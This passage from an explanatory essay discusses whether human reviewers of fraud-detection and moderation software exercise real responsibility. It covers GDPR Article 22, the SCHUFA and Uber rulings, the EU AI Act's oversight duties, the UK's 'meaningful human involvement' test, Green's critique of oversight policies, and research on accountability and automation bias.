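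People's rules made the model's flags more precise on both sites. On Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, the rules and model together also did better than a comparison group whose keywords worked without a model, as in the AutoModerator tool that Reddit moderators use. Explanations saved time but did not improve the rules. On Reddit, showing people the words the model relied on most led them to write worse rules, possibly because the list included a swear word that people there often use harmlessly.

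Precision can rise while more abusive comments stay up. Suppose a model flags 1,000 comments and 580 are abusive. If the chosen keywords cover 400 of the flags and 300 of those are abusive, precision rises from 58% to 75%, but the other 280 abusive comments the model flagged stay up unless a person finds them. Lai and colleagues accepted this because volunteer moderators can't read everything. It would be harder to accept for threats of violence.

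The participants were not moderators, and they had no correct answers to test their rules against. A moderation team could label a small sample before switching a rule on. If 45 of 50 flagged comments are abusive, the rule's precision is probably between 79% and 96%. The team would have to repeat the test when the community's language changes and before using the rule in another community.

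## What makes the reviewer's final responsibility real?

A reviewer who confirms every flag formally makes the decisions, but the detector's output determines every outcome. Whether the reviewer had a real part in a decision matters legally, because people have extra rights when software alone decides about them.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The regulation's preamble gives monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law may authorise. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at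 least give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, made it harder for an insurer to get around the word "solely" by having someone click "confirm" on every refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay loans and passed the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had arrived at her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the details as trade secrets and said that the banks made the decisions.

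The court held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. It also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would get no explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring and the bank generally couldn't.

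Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, notes that the judgment rests on that factual finding about the banks. The same score could therefore be a decision at one office and only advice at another, depending on what staff do with it. The court didn't say what percentage counts as "almost all". At the insurer in the earlier example, reviewers refuse 125 of the 585 flagged claims, or 21%, which is far below "almost all". An office whose reviewers upheld 97% of flags would be much more like the banks.

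SCHUFA's scores went to other companies, but many insurers run their own detectors. For these insurers, the question is whether staff played more than a token part in the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this question for drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. In their guidance, European data protection authorities similarly call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

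Article 22 doesn't apply if a reviewer's involvement is real, so the claimant can't use it to demand an explanation of the detector or a second review. An office therefore benefits from having a token reviewer as long as nobody examines what the reviewer does.

### What the EU AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" systems even where a person makes the final decision. Article 14 requires providers to build each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article explicitly mentions. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

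Article 14 requires providers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to show that reviewers catch the system's mistakes. In the experiment on warnings described earlier, people who had been warned noticed more errors but were no better at estimating how often the AI was wrong.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including those relevant here. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared according to European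 Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

The same amendment loosened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The Act also covers fewer fraud detectors than one might expect:

| Software | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
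| Judges whether someone qualifies for public benefits, or should lose or repay them | Yes |
| Scores people's creditworthiness | Yes, unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud |
| Assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance | Yes |
| Flags suspicious car insurance claims | Not listed |
| Works as a polygraph or similar tool for the police | Yes, where the law allows such tools at all |
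| Helps tax or customs authorities with administrative proceedings | Not as law enforcement |

The Act would probably cover a welfare system like Amsterdam's and a police program like VeriPol, so it regulates police lie detectors without banning them. Article 14 doesn't help the driver whose car insurance claim was flagged, who has to rely on data protection and insurance law. The Act requires two people to confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, with some exceptions for the police, but it has no such rule for fraud flags.

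### The British test

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general ban on solely automated decisions with a set of conditions. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Organisations may make significant decisions solely by automated means, with tighter limits when the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the people affected about each decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

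This rules out the reviewer who only clicks "confirm", but the Act doesn't specify how much involvement is enough, and offices may misjudge whether their own reviews qualify. In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reported on its contacts with more than 30 employers. Most did not recognise that they were making solely automated decisions without the required safeguards.

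### Green's objection

These rules all assume that a reviewer with enough authority and information can correct the software. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require human input to be "meaningful".

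One flaw he finds is that people can't do what the policies require. They follow wrong advice, override good advice, and do no better when the software gives explanations. Policies that restrict only fully automated decisions are even weaker, because an agency can get around them by adding a person with little influence.

The second flaw is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a faulty algorithm look safe without fixing it. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the official who has the final say, and the vendor can do the same while still advertising the software's accuracy. In Green's view, these policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

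Courts have used the reasoning he criticises. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a secret commercial risk score when sentencing, as long as the score was not the deciding factor. That safeguard works only if judges can give the score its proper weight, which the court did not test.

Green proposes to move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval.

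### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes what the reviewer can become under such policies: a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over what the system did. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Much of the blame went to the operators and the pilots. But the operators had received misleading information in the control room. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand when the autopilot switched off, after years in which automation had left them little practice at it.

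A fraud reviewer can end up in the same position. Suppose an office gives reviewers ten minutes for each flag, shows them a score of 82% and refuses an honest driver's claim. If the driver sues, the office can say that a trained employee examined the file.

Reviewers can also shift blame to the software, as Köbis worried people would when accusing someone. A reviewer might say that the software flagged the claim while the office says that the reviewer refused it, leaving no one to answer to the driver for the mistake.

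### How far the objection reaches

Green's first point is strong for reviewers who see only what the detector sees, but weaker for those who can find out more. Senegal's tax inspectors chose better audits than the algorithm did, and people who could search the web improved on GPT-4o's accuracy on statements it was unsure about, when it could not search. So the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too general, and an office can measure whether its own reviewers can.

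There are also reasons besides accuracy to involve a person, such as hearing a claimant's explanation, but they don't justify a token reviewer, who never hears the claimant either.

Article 14 is only one of the AI Act's requirements. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, check their data and reach a suitable level of accuracy, so the law doesn't rely on the reviewer alone. This partly answers the second point, but an organisation can still meet the oversight requirement without ever testing its reviewers.

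That leaves the proposal to demand proof before use, which seems to me the part of Green's argument that is hardest to reject. The calculation is simple enough for any fraud office. If both kinds of error cost the same, reviewing a queue of flags is better than paying every claim in it only when:

share of right flags upheld / share of wrong flags upheld > honest claims in the queue / frauds in the queue

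For the insurer, the right-hand side is 495/90, or 5.5. Its reviewers pass because they uphold 89% of correct flags and 9% of wrong ones, a ratio of 9.8. Reviewers who judged flagged claims as accurately as people detect lies in laboratory studies would uphold 47% of correct flags and 39% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.2, which is far below 5.5.

The insurer could run this test on old claims already known to be fraudulent or honest. With 100 of each, the result above would be only just convincing, because the true share of wrong flags upheld could be as high as 16%, which would lower the ratio to about 5.5. A small office would need to pool its cases with other offices.

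The evidence for public approval, the second stage of the proposal, is weaker. Dutch lawmakers were among those criticised in the childcare benefits inquiry, and in Amsterdam only the pilot showed that Smart Check was no better than the old process. A public body's approval is worth more when the body has seen trial results.

### Does being accountable make people check?

The usual hope is that people who have to answer for a decision will take more care over it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Participants did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction, and they could check the aid against accurate instruments. The researchers made some participants accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for narrower things such as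 speed.

People accountable for overall performance or for accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds than people who weren't accountable. Accountability for narrower goals did not bring the same benefit. Holding reviewers to a daily quota of closed cases therefore doesn't protect anyone from a wrong flag.

The participants were not professionals. In an earlier simulator study of airline pilots, some of the same researchers found that imposing accountability made no significant difference (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998). Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But this is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

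*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), helps to explain the difference. Accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under particular conditions. People have to know before forming an opinion that they will need to justify it, and they mustn't know which answer the audience prefers. The audience must be well informed, want accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about how people reached their judgement. People who know the preferred answer tend to move towards it, and those who learn of the audience only after deciding tend to defend what they have already said.

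Most fraud offices probably fail to meet at least one of these conditions. When managers celebrate money saved, staff can tell which answer they prefer. Reviewers who write down their reasons only after a complaint are defending a decision they have already made.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people judged better when they expected to justify their procedure than when they were accountable only for the outcome. Accountability for procedure suits fraud work, where the outcome often stays unknown but an auditor can always ask what the reviewer checked. Reviewers should therefore be accountable for how they reached a decision and, where the truth comes out, for whether it was right. They shouldn't be accountable for speed or for how often they agree with the detector.

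These experiments predate today's AI, and none of them involved accusing anyone of lying. They are the best available evidence, but we can only guess whether the effect carries over to fraud reviewers.

### Conditions an office can test

These findings suggest six conditions for a reviewer's responsibility to be real. An office, a regulator or a court can check each one, but the evidence behind them differs a lot:

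| Condition | How to test it | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Reviewers can finish the check that a typical flag calls for | Mixed |
| Access to evidence | Reviewers can get, and do get, information the detector did not have | The strongest of the six |
| Power to overrule without penalty | Clearing a claim carries no more risk for the reviewer than refusing it | No direct test |
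| Written reasons | The file names the evidence that settled the case, not just the score | Indirect, from experiments on accountability |
| Appeal for the person flagged | Someone who has not seen the flag or the first decision can change the result | Records of offices without it, but no experiments |
| Measured rates of overruling and error | The office knows how often reviewers uphold wrong flags and clear right ones | Shows whether the others work, but feedback alone has mixed effects |

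Lack of time is the most common complaint. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that human overseers are "on a tight schedule", according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). But the earlier evidence on time pressure suggests that extra minutes probably help only if reviewers have evidence to check, so access to evidence matters more than time.

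In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, judges who could move the classifier's score by only ten points did far better than those who could overrule it freely. On accuracy alone, an office whose reviewers have only a statement to read should limit their power to overrule. But a reviewer who can't change the result isn't responsible for it, and an office in that position would do better to admit that its software decides and give claimants the rights that go with an automated decision.

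Where reviewers do have the power, the office's own checks can discourage them from using it. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a chance *q* that a flagged claim is fraudulent. Let *a* be the chance that a wrongly cleared fraud comes back to the reviewer, and *s* the chance that a wrongful refusal does. If the blame is equally unpleasant either way, clearing the claim is the safer choice for the reviewer only when:

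*q* < *s* / (*a* + *s*)

If wrongful clearances and wrongful refusals are equally likely to be discovered, a reviewer who wants to avoid being caught in a mistake will clear any claim that is more likely honest than not. But suppose the office audits only cleared flags and finds half the frauds among them, while 5% of wrongly refused claimants win an appeal. The same reviewer would then refuse any claim with more than a 9% chance of being fraudulent (0.05/0.55). A typical flag at the insurer has a 15% chance of being right, so the reviewer would refuse the claim, although 85% of such claimants are honest. Requiring a supervisor's signature only for overruling the detector also pushes reviewers toward refusal. The remedy is to audit refusals as heavily as clearances.

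Written reasons are more useful if the reviewer drafts them before seeing the flag, for the same reason that Lerner and Tetlock found people must be made accountable before they form an opinion. Written reasons also give the claimant something specific to dispute, such as the office's view that a repair invoice is forged. If a language model drafts the reasons from the detector's output, they are no longer evidence that the reviewer considered anything.

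An appeal works only if people know about it in time, and many of the people accused in Michigan did not. Appeals also catch only wrongful accusations, not missed fraud, because people don't appeal when they are paid.

How often reviewers overrule the detector is the easiest figure to collect and the easiest to misread. The insurer's reviewers overrule 79% of flags and are right to, whereas with a detector whose flags were 95% correct, the same rate would be a disaster. The figure becomes informative next to the detector's precision, which the office can estimate by investigating a random sample of flagged claims in full. If reviewers uphold a share *u* of flags and only a share *p* are right, then:

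wrongful refusals, as a share of all flags ≥ *u* − *p*

At the insurer, *u* is 21% and *p* is 15%, so reviewers wrongly refused at least 35 of the 585 claimants; the true number in the example is 45. If they had upheld 97% of the same flags, they would have wrongly refused at least 477 honest people, which would be enough to conclude that their responsibility was only formal. A court considering whether an office "draws strongly" on its detector could ask for the same two numbers.
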